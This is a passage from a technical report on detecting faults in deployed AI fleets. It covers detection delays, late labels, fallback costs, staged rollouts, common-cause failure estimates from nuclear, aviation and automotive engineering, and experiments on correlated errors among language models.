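The right weights depend on *q*₁, which nobody knows before the fault. A score tuned for a 20% failure rate drifts downwards when the actual rate is below about 8%, so it would catch a rise to 5% only by chance. A score tuned for 8% detects a rise to 20% in about 41 requests, compared with 31 for the score tuned for 20%. Guessing too low therefore does much less harm than guessing too high, and Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend tuning to the low end of the plausible range.

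### Why real monitors are slower

The formula assumes that someone can tell a failure from a success, but the checker is often another model, which can make mistakes. Suppose it misses 20% of failures and flags 5% of good answers. When the true failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, the flagged share rises from 6.5% to 20%, and detection takes about 92 requests instead of 31. When the true rate rises from 2% to 8%, detection takes about 660 requests instead of 174. If the checker is prone to the same error that caused the fault, the flagged share may not rise at all.

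Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared actual detection delays with the theoretical minimum inside single answers. The task was to detect when a language model starts to make things up, using 33 signals per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The two fastest detectors took 11.5 and 13.4 tokens when they caught the onset, and they caught it in only 24% and 30% of cases.

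Most of the gap comes from the score, which combines 33 signals into one number that carries less than a quarter of the information the signals seem to contain. Recalibrating the score, adding signals and changing the training objective all helped little. The false-alarm limit was also lenient. It allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, or roughly one per clean answer, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens. The results come from a single dataset, but they are a good reason to treat any delay from the formula as a best case.

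Dependence between requests can cause false alarms. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed model's interactions form a dependent process, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back. In the CUSUM example, four failures in a row trigger the alarm, so an agent that retries one impossible request four times would trigger it even with nothing wrong in the fleet. Counting each conversation or task once avoids this but leaves fewer independent observations. If ten requests in a conversation always succeed or fail together, the detection delay becomes 31 conversations, or 310 requests.

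Xie lists recalibration, fallback, auditing, human review and suspension of a single feature as possible responses to an alarm. That range is useful because a statistical alarm shows only that the monitored score has changed, and the cause may be harmless.

### Pooling requests across the fleet

Every replica affected by a shared fault provides evidence about it, which helps the operator. In a fleet of 100 replicas, each with one checked request per minute, allowing one false alarm per week across the fleet means allowing one per 1,008,000 checked requests. This raises the threshold from 9.2 to 13.8, and detecting a jump from 2% to 20% takes about 46 requests.

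If every replica has its own monitor, each monitor takes 46 minutes to collect 46 requests. With a hundred monitors, the first alarm typically comes after about thirteen minutes, because some replica has an unlucky streak early. A single monitor that reads the requests from all the replicas collects 46 in 28 seconds.

A pooled monitor is slow to detect a fault in one replica. If only one of the hundred replicas fails on 20% of its requests, the fleet's failure rate rises from 2% to 2.18%, and even a pooled monitor tuned for that change would need more than a day to detect it. The replica's own monitor still needs 46 minutes. Operators can run both pooled and per-replica monitors, along with one for each failure domain, such as a release or a region. For a fault of this size, doubling the number of monitors adds only about two requests to each delay if the total number of false alarms is held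 constant.

Checking takes effort, so operators usually check only a sample. Zhou and colleagues calculate the delay in real use by dividing the number of checked outcomes an alarm needs by the share of traffic checked. If reviewers check 1% of requests, an alarm that needs 46 checks comes after about 4,600 answers have gone out.

### Late labels

All these delays start from the moment when someone knows whether a request succeeded. On a long agent task that can take hours. Suppose a fault makes agents plan badly at the start of a task, and the mistake becomes visible only when the task ends four hours later. The detection delay is then

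wait for the outcome + checked requests needed / checked requests per minute.

The pooled monitor raises its alarm after four hours and 28 seconds, and the first of the hundred separate monitors does so after about four hours and 13 minutes. Pooling therefore shortens the detection delay by 5%, compared with 96% if outcomes arrived immediately. If the fleet starts 100 tasks a minute, it starts 24,000 under the fault before the first relevant outcome arrives.

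*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for a classifier in mental health care, where the outcome is whether a patient seeks treatment. Its detector raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the detector raised an alarm shortly after the decline began. When they were delayed by one month, it never did so in the simulated period. However, the delay took up 18 of the 20 simulated steps, which nearly guaranteed this result.

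*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for a related kind of monitor, that late labels slow detection but preserve the guarantee on false alarms, provided the delay is independent of the outcome. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for performance estimates, which are biased when the outcome or the model's own decision affects which labels arrive, and otherwise only lag.

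Agent tasks probably take longer to fail than to succeed, which delays detection when a monitor computes the failure rate from finished tasks. Successful tasks tend to finish, while failing ones may loop until they hit a time limit. Suppose successes take half an hour and failures take four hours, with 100 new tasks starting every minute, and the failure rate jumps from 2% to 20%. Half an hour after the jump, the monitor receives 80 successes a minute and 2 failures from tasks that started before it. The apparent failure rate is 2.4%, and it stays there for another three and a half hours. But the number of tasks finishing per minute has dropped by 18%, so an operator who also counts completions could notice the fault much earlier.

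Completion counts are a proxy, a signal that is available before the true outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the wait for labels as a blind period in which operators depend on proxies of unknown quality. One common method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence, but its estimates tend to be too high when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, which is when operators need them. Monitors that read an agent's steps while it works are another proxy, and their value depends on how well they perform in experiments.

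### When falling back costs more than the fault

Even a prompt alarm helps only if the fallback is better than the faulty system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated switching to a fallback in 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. The system failed on 2% of tasks until task 1,000 and then on either 20% or 8%. When a monitor raised an alarm, it moved all later tasks to the fallback. The fallback failed on 1% of tasks and added a fixed penalty to each one, on a scale where a failure counts as 1.

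| | Failure rate rises to 20% | Failure rate rises to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with an alarm | 100% | 45.2% |
| Mean delay when there was an alarm | 55 tasks | 490 tasks |
| Failures per stream without the fallback | 219.9 | 100.2 |
| Failures per stream with the fallback | 40.6 | 84.1 |
| Fallback cost per task at which it stops paying | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The monitor missed the smaller fault in more than half of the streams, even with 1,000 tasks to find it. Its delays are also well above the 31 and 174 requests from the CUSUM formula, partly because its limit on false alarms was stricter. deVadoss allowed a 5% chance of any false alarm during the monitored period, whereas a CUSUM set to one false alarm per 10,000 requests would raise a false alarm in about 18% of healthy streams of this length.

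The last row follows from subtraction. Each task moved to the fallback avoids 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 failures on average, so moving tasks reduces the expected loss if the extra cost per task is below 0.19. At a cost of 0.15, the total loss per stream fell from 219.9 to 182.2. At 0.20, it rose to 229.4 despite far fewer failures. An operator judged only by the number of incidents would choose the fallback in both cases.

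A late alarm doesn't change the break-even cost, because it reduces the benefit and the cost in the same proportion. But the break-even cost does depend on what the fallback shares with the main system. If both read the same corrupted database and the fallback fails on 15% of tasks, the break-even cost drops from 0.19 to 0.05.

False alarms add to the losses. With a fallback penalty of 0.15, each task moved while the system is healthy loses 0.14. If there is one false alarm per 10,000 tasks and it takes 1,000 tasks to clear, the loss is 140, compared with the 200 failures that the healthy system would cause anyway. It is therefore useful to be able to leave the fallback quickly as well as enter it quickly.

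The simulation is entirely synthetic, and in it the monitor learns each outcome at once. With late labels, the alarms would come later still.

### How a staged rollout buys time

A staged rollout works differently from a better monitor, because it postpones the large harm. If a bad release first goes to 1% of the fleet, it can't harm the other 99% until the operator extends it. For fleet-wide damage, the time to harm is therefore at least the waiting period, and the operator chooses how long that is. The wait is long enough, on average, if

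*L* + *n* / (*x* × *c*) + *S* ≤ waiting period,

where *L* is the delay of the labels, *n* is the number of checked requests needed for an alarm, *x* is the share of the fleet in the first stage, *c* is the number of checked requests per minute across the whole fleet, and *S* is the time it takes to stop the rollout.

Suppose the fleet answers 10,000 requests a minute, reviewers check 1% of them, labels take an hour, and stopping takes ten minutes. With one false alarm per 10,000 checked requests, the average waits are:

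| Failure rate of the bad release, instead of 2% | Wait needed with 1% of the fleet | Wait needed with 10% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 hour 41 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 8% | about 4 hours | about 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 3% | nearly 3 days | about 8 hours |

A one-hour wait would be useless here because it would end just as the first label arrived. A two-hour wait with 1% of the fleet leaves time to use labels from the first 50 minutes, which is 50 checked requests. If the operator stops the rollout at four or more failures among them, the rule stops a good release 1.8% of the time. It stops the 20% release 99.4% of the time, the 8% release 57% of the time and the 3% release only 6% of the time, so an operator who sees fewer than four failures has learned very little about whether the release has the 3% fault.

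The number of users harmed before the rollout stops is roughly

(*n* / share checked + *x* × requests per minute × (*L* + *S*)) × rise in the failure rate.

The first term doesn't contain *x*, because a smaller first stage takes proportionally longer to gather the evidence. Staging therefore reduces extra failures only during the fixed delays, while the operator waits for labels and then stops the release. For the 20% release, most extra failures occur during these delays, so starting with 1% of the fleet instead of all of it cuts the total from about 127,000 to 1,800. For the 3% release, most occur while evidence accumulates, so a first stage of 10% causes only 15% more extra failures than a first stage of 1%. The larger stage also finishes in eight hours instead of nearly three days.

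Reviewers would do better still to use all 100 checks a minute on the first 1% of the fleet. They then examine every answer from the new release and detect even the 3% fault in less than two hours, including the label delay, but the rest of the fleet goes unchecked in the meantime. Another option is the shadow mode that Zhou and colleagues use for stored answers, in which the new version answers alongside the old one but its answers don't reach users. The operator can then wait as long as needed without harming anyone. This suits a chatbot better than an agent that sends emails, because the shadow copy can't send emails too.

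These calculations assume that the fault is active from the first minute and shows up in the first stage. A memory leak that takes three days to fill a machine's memory adds three days to the required wait. A bug that appears only at full load may stay hidden until the last stage, however long the earlier stages last. A corrupted customer database affects the old and new releases at the same time, so comparing them shows no difference.

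## How cars, aircraft and nuclear plants budget for shared failures

Three pressure sensors on one pipe protect an oil platform less well than they would if they failed independently, because sand in the pipe can wear out all three, and a technician who miscalibrates one may miscalibrate the others. Engineers in older safety-critical industries have budgeted for such shared failures for decades, and for the time a system needs to react after a failure.

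### Beta factors from a checklist

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Part 6 (IEC, 2010) includes a method for quantifying common-cause failures of hardware. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) explain in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* that engineers answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The answers earn points, and the total determines the beta factor. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) report in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that the factor can range from 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit that makes the decision, and from 1% to 10% for the sensors and for the valves that carry it out.

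These numbers rest largely on judgement. The standard cites two older methods as its basis but doesn't explain how its writers assigned the points. In one of those methods, from 1987, experts weighted eight factors to get a value between 0.01% and 30%. Hauge and colleagues add that real improvements have little effect on the checklist's result. An engineer who separates redundant parts better may get the same beta factor as before.

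Govardhan Rao and colleagues propose 70 questions and an open scoring rule for estimating the beta factor. Engineers rate ten defences, and weaker defences earn more points. They divide the total by the maximum possible score, then multiply by a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the company's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. A fictitious system that protects a plant from overpressure scored 56 out of 100, which gave a beta factor of 5.6% with a strong safety culture. Judging the company's safety culture to be poor would triple that to 16.8% for the same equipment.

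### What operating records add

Hauge and colleagues compared the usual assumptions with about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. With the operators' staff, they looked for dangerous failures that automatic tests had missed and worked out which had a common cause. The resulting beta factors were two to four times those in the industry's 2013 handbook.

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | Beta factor in the handbook | New beta factor |
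|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

For shutdown valves, the 1/β limit on what redundancy can gain therefore drops from 20 to about eight.

The new values are uncertain too. Of 54 level transmitters that failed, 13 failed in three shared events, including nine in a single event. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. Counting each shared event as a pair of failures gives 13%, and a formula that requires a guess at the size of each redundant group gives 18%. The reviewers also counted failures as shared when the components belonged to different safety systems, which can raise the estimate. The number of shared events in a given equipment group ranged from none at some installations to very many at others.

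The researchers had too little data to publish a result for safety logic, the computers that decide when to shut a plant down. This makes the figures less useful for AI, because these computers resemble AI replicas more closely than valves do.

A single nuclear plant sees few shared failures, so the nuclear industry pools its records. An international data exchange started in 1994 collects events from nine countries. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes how analysts in the United States search plants' reports of incidents and failed equipment, and base their estimates on the most recent 15 years. The laboratory's latest set of estimates, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), uses data through 2020.

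Nuclear analysts usually replace the beta factor with alpha factors, the fractions of failure events that involve one, two, three and so on of the components in a group. Suppose that, out of 100 failure events in a group of three pumps, 95 disable one pump, three disable two and two disable all three. That makes 107 pump failures, 12 of them shared, so the beta factor is about 11%. An engineer who used only the beta factor would treat those 12 failures as four events that each disable all three pumps, and would estimate twice the actual rate of total loss.

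### Why identical software needs a different backup

Two identical valves usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a program have the same defects from the day they are installed, and the same input can trigger a defect in both. The beta factor for such a defect is close to 1, whatever score the hardware gets.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats this as a separate problem. In its guidance on digital control systems, NRC (2024) warns that hidden design defects can survive development, verification and testing, and that an unusual plant condition can then trigger them in redundant parts of a safety system. An earlier draft, NRC (2015), noted that software errors could defeat hardware redundancy. According to the notice for the current version, NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19*, reviewers evaluate defence in depth (several layers of protection)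 and diversity (different ways of performing the same function). Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that regulators elsewhere agree that both are needed but accept various methods of demonstrating them.

Aircraft makers have even less room for shared failures. Certification rules for large aircraft forbid designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, and regulators expect catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If each flight computer fails once every 100,000 hours, a redundant set meets that target only with a beta factor below 0.01%. Makers could not confirm such a low value in test flights, so they rely on design instead. For example, the Boeing 777's primary flight computers contain three different types of processor.

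Knight and Leveson found that diversity doesn't remove every shared mistake. It can also introduce new errors. Hauge and colleagues point out that when a site has more types of device, technicians work on each type less often and know it less well.

### A time budget for steering

In ISO 26262, the car makers' version of time to harm is the fault-tolerant time interval. Within that interval, the car must detect the fault (the fault detection time interval) and then reach a safe state or a temporary emergency mode (the fault reaction time interval).

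Suppose a steering motor fails on a motorway and turns the car towards the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s². If the car starts 0.8 metres from the lane line, it reaches the line after

√(2 × 0.8 / 2.5) = 0.8 seconds.

A monitor reads the motor's torque every 20 milliseconds and detects a fault after three bad readings in a row, so detection takes up to 60 milliseconds. Cutting the power takes another 40. The total is at most 100 milliseconds, an eighth of the interval, so an engineer might be tempted to save money with a slower monitor.

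But the car keeps drifting sideways after the motor has stopped, until the driver steers back. If the power goes off after 100 milliseconds, the car is drifting at 0.25 metres per second, and the driver has about three seconds before the car reaches the line. If it goes off after 400 milliseconds, the car is drifting at one metre per second and the driver has 0.6 seconds, which may be too little for someone taken by surprise. A fallback can start before the hazard and still be too late, because it needs time to work.

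### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two controllers are different because running several copies of a learned component doesn't protect against design faults that all the copies share.

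Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a version for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Before the robot drives, they compute a safe region, the set of sideways and heading errors from which the simple controller provably brings the robot back without breaking the limit. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the simple controller. On the road, the following happens twenty times a second:

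1. The high-performance controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The decision module predicts the robot's position if it carried out the proposal.
3. If the predicted position is inside the safe region, the robot carries out the proposal.
4. If it is outside, the simple controller takes over immediately, while the robot is still in a position from which it can recover.
5. The high-performance controller gets control back once the robot is close to its path again.

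Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control period. The worst case is only the longest time the researchers observed, and they want to analyse it further. Recovery takes far longer, with the simple controller needing 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average to bring the robot back in simulations.

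The guarantee depended on how accurately the model predicted the robot's motion. In an idealised simulation, predicting one control period ahead kept every run within the one-metre limit. On the real robot, where the model was less accurate, the same setting allowed deviations of up to 11.4 metres after the researchers injected faults. With ten periods, the largest deviation was 1.11 metres. Only fifteen periods, or three quarters of a second, kept the robot within the limit on every test circle, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. Predicting further ahead also makes the module switch earlier, so the robot uses its better controller less.

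A Simplex monitor also protects only the property its designers specify. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars whose planner skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted their fuel budget without driving dangerously. In 108 runs per method, a Simplex monitor for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of missions, the same as without any monitor.

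A monitor that checked the mission rules against the car's current state had a detection rate of 41%, but the success rate stayed at 44% because the monitor often intervened too late to save the mission. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out had a detection rate of 59% and raised the success rate to 73%. The simulations are simple, but they clearly show the difference between detecting a problem and detecting it early enough to act.

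### Where the comparison with AI services breaks down

The robot's safe region has two dimensions and a limit of one metre. There is no agreed equivalent for a language model's answers, and it would be hard to predict the consequences of an email the way the decision module predicts a position. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept that engineers can't completely specify the behaviour of systems that contain such models. They propose formal checks on the parts whose correctness engineers can define, with a Simplex layer around the whole system. Their paper is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots, which often have a simple physical controller to fall back on.

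An AI service often falls back to a smaller language model that is also unverified, and many of its monitors are language models too. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards don't allow a safety layer to rely on unverifiable machine-learning output, so a language-model monitor would violate them. A full stop is easier to verify, but stopping a whole fleet at once can create hazards, as robotaxi stoppages have shown.

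The failure rates from these industries don't carry over to AI inference systems. Govardhan Rao and colleagues' checklist gives credit for techniques and hardware with more than five years of successful use, and US nuclear analysts use 15 years of data. A new model release can replace the weights and the serving engine together, so failure counts from the old release may be a poor guide to the new one. An operator would have no reason to trust a 5% beta factor taken from a valve handbook.

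Simplex still works for narrow properties. Suppose agents that pay invoices may spend at most $50,000 a day in total. A few lines of ordinary code can track the day's total and block any payment that would push it over the limit. The safe region is any total up to $50,000, and the fallback is to pay nothing more. But this check would allow a $2,000 payment to the wrong supplier, just as the collision monitor allowed the skipped checkpoints.

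### What an AI operator can use today

To set the time budget, the operator only has to decide what counts as harm and find the shortest time in which a fault could cause it. This requires neither a safe region nor a verified model. Using the shortest time instead of the average changes some designs. If agents approve refunds that are sent in an hourly batch, a wrong refund waits half an hour on average, but one approved a minute before the batch waits only a minute. Holding every refund for an hour guarantees an hour to respond, which the operator can divide into, say, 45 minutes for detection, ten for a person to decide and five to cut off the agents' access. If the monitor needs two hours to detect the faults that matter, the operator can see from the budget, before any incident, that the hold is too short.

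The independence analysis also works without failure rates. Many of the checklist questions apply to an AI service, although their scores don't. Engineers ask whether technicians service redundant channels at different times, and an AI operator can ask whether updates reach replicas at different times. Questions about separate power supplies and different technologies become questions about separate zones and different model families. A "no" to any of these questions identifies a shared cause of failure to remove, even if its frequency is unknown.

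Bansal and colleagues offer a more systematic method. To decide which outputs of the learned system the safety layer may use, they graph which functions depend on which others, and call two functions independent if no path of dependence leads from one to the other. This definition is too weak for shared failures, because two functions that read the same faulty camera count as independent if neither uses the other's output. An AI operator who draws such a graph for a main model and its backup would also need to trace both back to everything they have in common, such as a search index or a login service.

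## Experiments on whether AI models fail on the same inputs

Beta factors for valves poorly predict how often language models fail together, so researchers have to measure joint failures in the models directly. They give several systems the same inputs, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the systems failed independently. The method comes from an earlier experiment on human-written programs.

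### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's output. The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a small anti-missile program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that acceptance testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with a trusted reference program's.

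Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the cases. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the chance that more than one program fails on a case is

1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁,

where *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇) is the chance that none fails and *P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million cases. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

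A majority vote of three programs still helped, failing on about 40 cases per million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one case per million. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17 instead of 600.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, but programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. This mistake made each of their programs fail on 71 to 206 cases, but two or more of them failed together on only eight. Other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

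Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that its student programmers had worked without a disciplined process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In their own project with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

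In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that joint failures should be counted rather than identical faults, because a voter compares outputs, and that their critics had never tested for joint failures. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's shorter one. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

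The reply seems convincing on independence. The size of the effect is less certain, because the programs were student work of modest length and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

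Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs to the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software researcher's blog Shape of Code, compares the joint failures per million cases.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
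|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 (Pascal) | about 126 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI programs in Pascal failed together 71 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs, but in absolute numbers the AI programs failed together about a third as often. The ratio tends to rise as programs improve because the expected number of joint failures shrinks roughly with the square of the failure rate. The nearly equal counts in the three languages are more worrying for anyone who hopes to gain diversity by changing the language. They are consistent with a misreading of the task that is unrelated to the language. The specification has also been public for decades, so the agents may have seen solutions during training.

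### When two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' answers to questions, covering more than 350 models. The researchers used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

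When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, and chance would give 13%. An operator who compares two models' answers and treats a mismatch as an alarm would therefore miss 60% of the joint errors on Helm.

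Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models that err independently will pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement could therefore come from questions with an especially tempting wrong option.

Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their joint errors, according to the fitted equation. Selection may explain part of this, since the questions that good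 models still get wrong include the most misleading ones and those whose official answer is wrong. Even so, the models an operator would most like to combine are the ones whose errors match most often.

Company names are also an unreliable sign that models are independent. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

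Shared errors also weaken monitors that use a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It overrated some models from its own company by an especially large amount.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict joint failure from ordinary text, before anyone has seen the models fail. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two responses compress together than apart. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x* and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance is

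(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Texts that share many patterns have a small distance. Texts can also seem similar merely because they use the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled distances didn't explain. They then tested whether this measure predicted matching wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, correcting for tempting wrong options.

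Greater distance between two models predicted fewer matching errors, but only weakly. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero on only four. The rate of matching errors above chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, fell by 48% from the closest pairs by this distance (0.167) to the farthest apart (0.086). Similarity of meaning hardly separated the pairs. An operator could use the distance measure to shortlist backup models cheaply, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so it would still need to test the shortlisted models on its own tasks.

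### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairs are not enough to judge a larger group. If a service chooses one model's answer for each question, whether by voting or by routing the question to a suitable model, its accuracy can't exceed

1 − the share of questions that all the models get wrong.

The average correlation between pairs doesn't determine that share. Here are two imaginary groups of three models, each answering four questions.

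| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | None | Model 3 |

In both groups, every model is wrong on half the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence would predict. A perfect router could get 100% in group A but only 75% in group B, while a majority vote gets 25% in group A and 75% in group B. The perfect router's accuracy is therefore a ceiling on what a combination can achieve, but an operator can't use it to predict whether a vote will come close.

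In 2026, researchers applied this ceiling to 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, so choosing among their answers could get at most 94.8% right. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of the mathematics problems. The copula had closely matched the error counts of twelve models on yes-or-no medical questions, but that fit does not seem to extend to larger groups and open-ended answers. All the models failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks.

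Multiple-choice tests tend to hide such failures, because at least one of 67 models will usually guess the right option. When the models answered a set of difficult science questions without any options, they all failed on the same 12.7%. An error in the answer key would look the same as a failure of all 67 models, so some of these percentages may be a little too high.

In this study, combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless the operator had a good way to tell which model suited each question. The ceiling doesn't apply to a fallback that refuses to answer or calls in a person, because it doesn't return any model's answer.

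### Copies of one model

Most fleets run copies of a single model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how much extra copies help in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player follows one of two hidden conventions for reading hints. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Each model did this four separate times per game. Beaumaster and Schrater then counted how often three observers of the same player were all wrong.

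They express the result as the number of independent observers who would fail together equally rarely:

ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong).

The score is 3 for three independent observers and 1 for three who always err together. The results are for players who had received at least one hint, so that the models had some evidence to use.

| Three observers | One is wrong | All three are wrong | All three, if independent | Worth in independent observers |
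|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini copies | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 copies | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 copies | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The best model made about a third as many errors as the weakest, but three copies of it still failed together more than half as often. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three did too in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. A better model mainly makes fewer of the errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which a vote would have caught anyway. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as much text per answer, but its accuracy on these players stayed the same.

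Three different Claude models failed together slightly less often than three copies of the best one, although each was less accurate on average. All of these models come from one company.

Model copies that received no hint showed a simpler kind of shared error. Most chose convention A, which came first in the prompt, although they had no basis for preferring it. An operator might mistake this agreement for confidence.

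Beaumaster and Schrater also point out that shared errors can be an advantage. Take two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. If it fails when either is wrong, as in a chain of steps that must all be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. Using different models is therefore better suited to a backup than to such a chain.

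### A vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested voting on a task close to real use. Their system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website, turns the page into images, and has a vision model read the official hazard statements. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of statements matches the agency's record. To test the reading step alone, they saved the pages and gave the same images to three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

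Each of the three models read the pages for nine substances ten times. Server errors at Gemini caused the loss of three of the 270 runs, leaving 267 valid. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement, but the models' results differed clearly on the other seven. The vote kept every statement that a majority of the available models reported.

| | Failed runs on the seven substances | Estimated failure rate in use |
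|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 34–38% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

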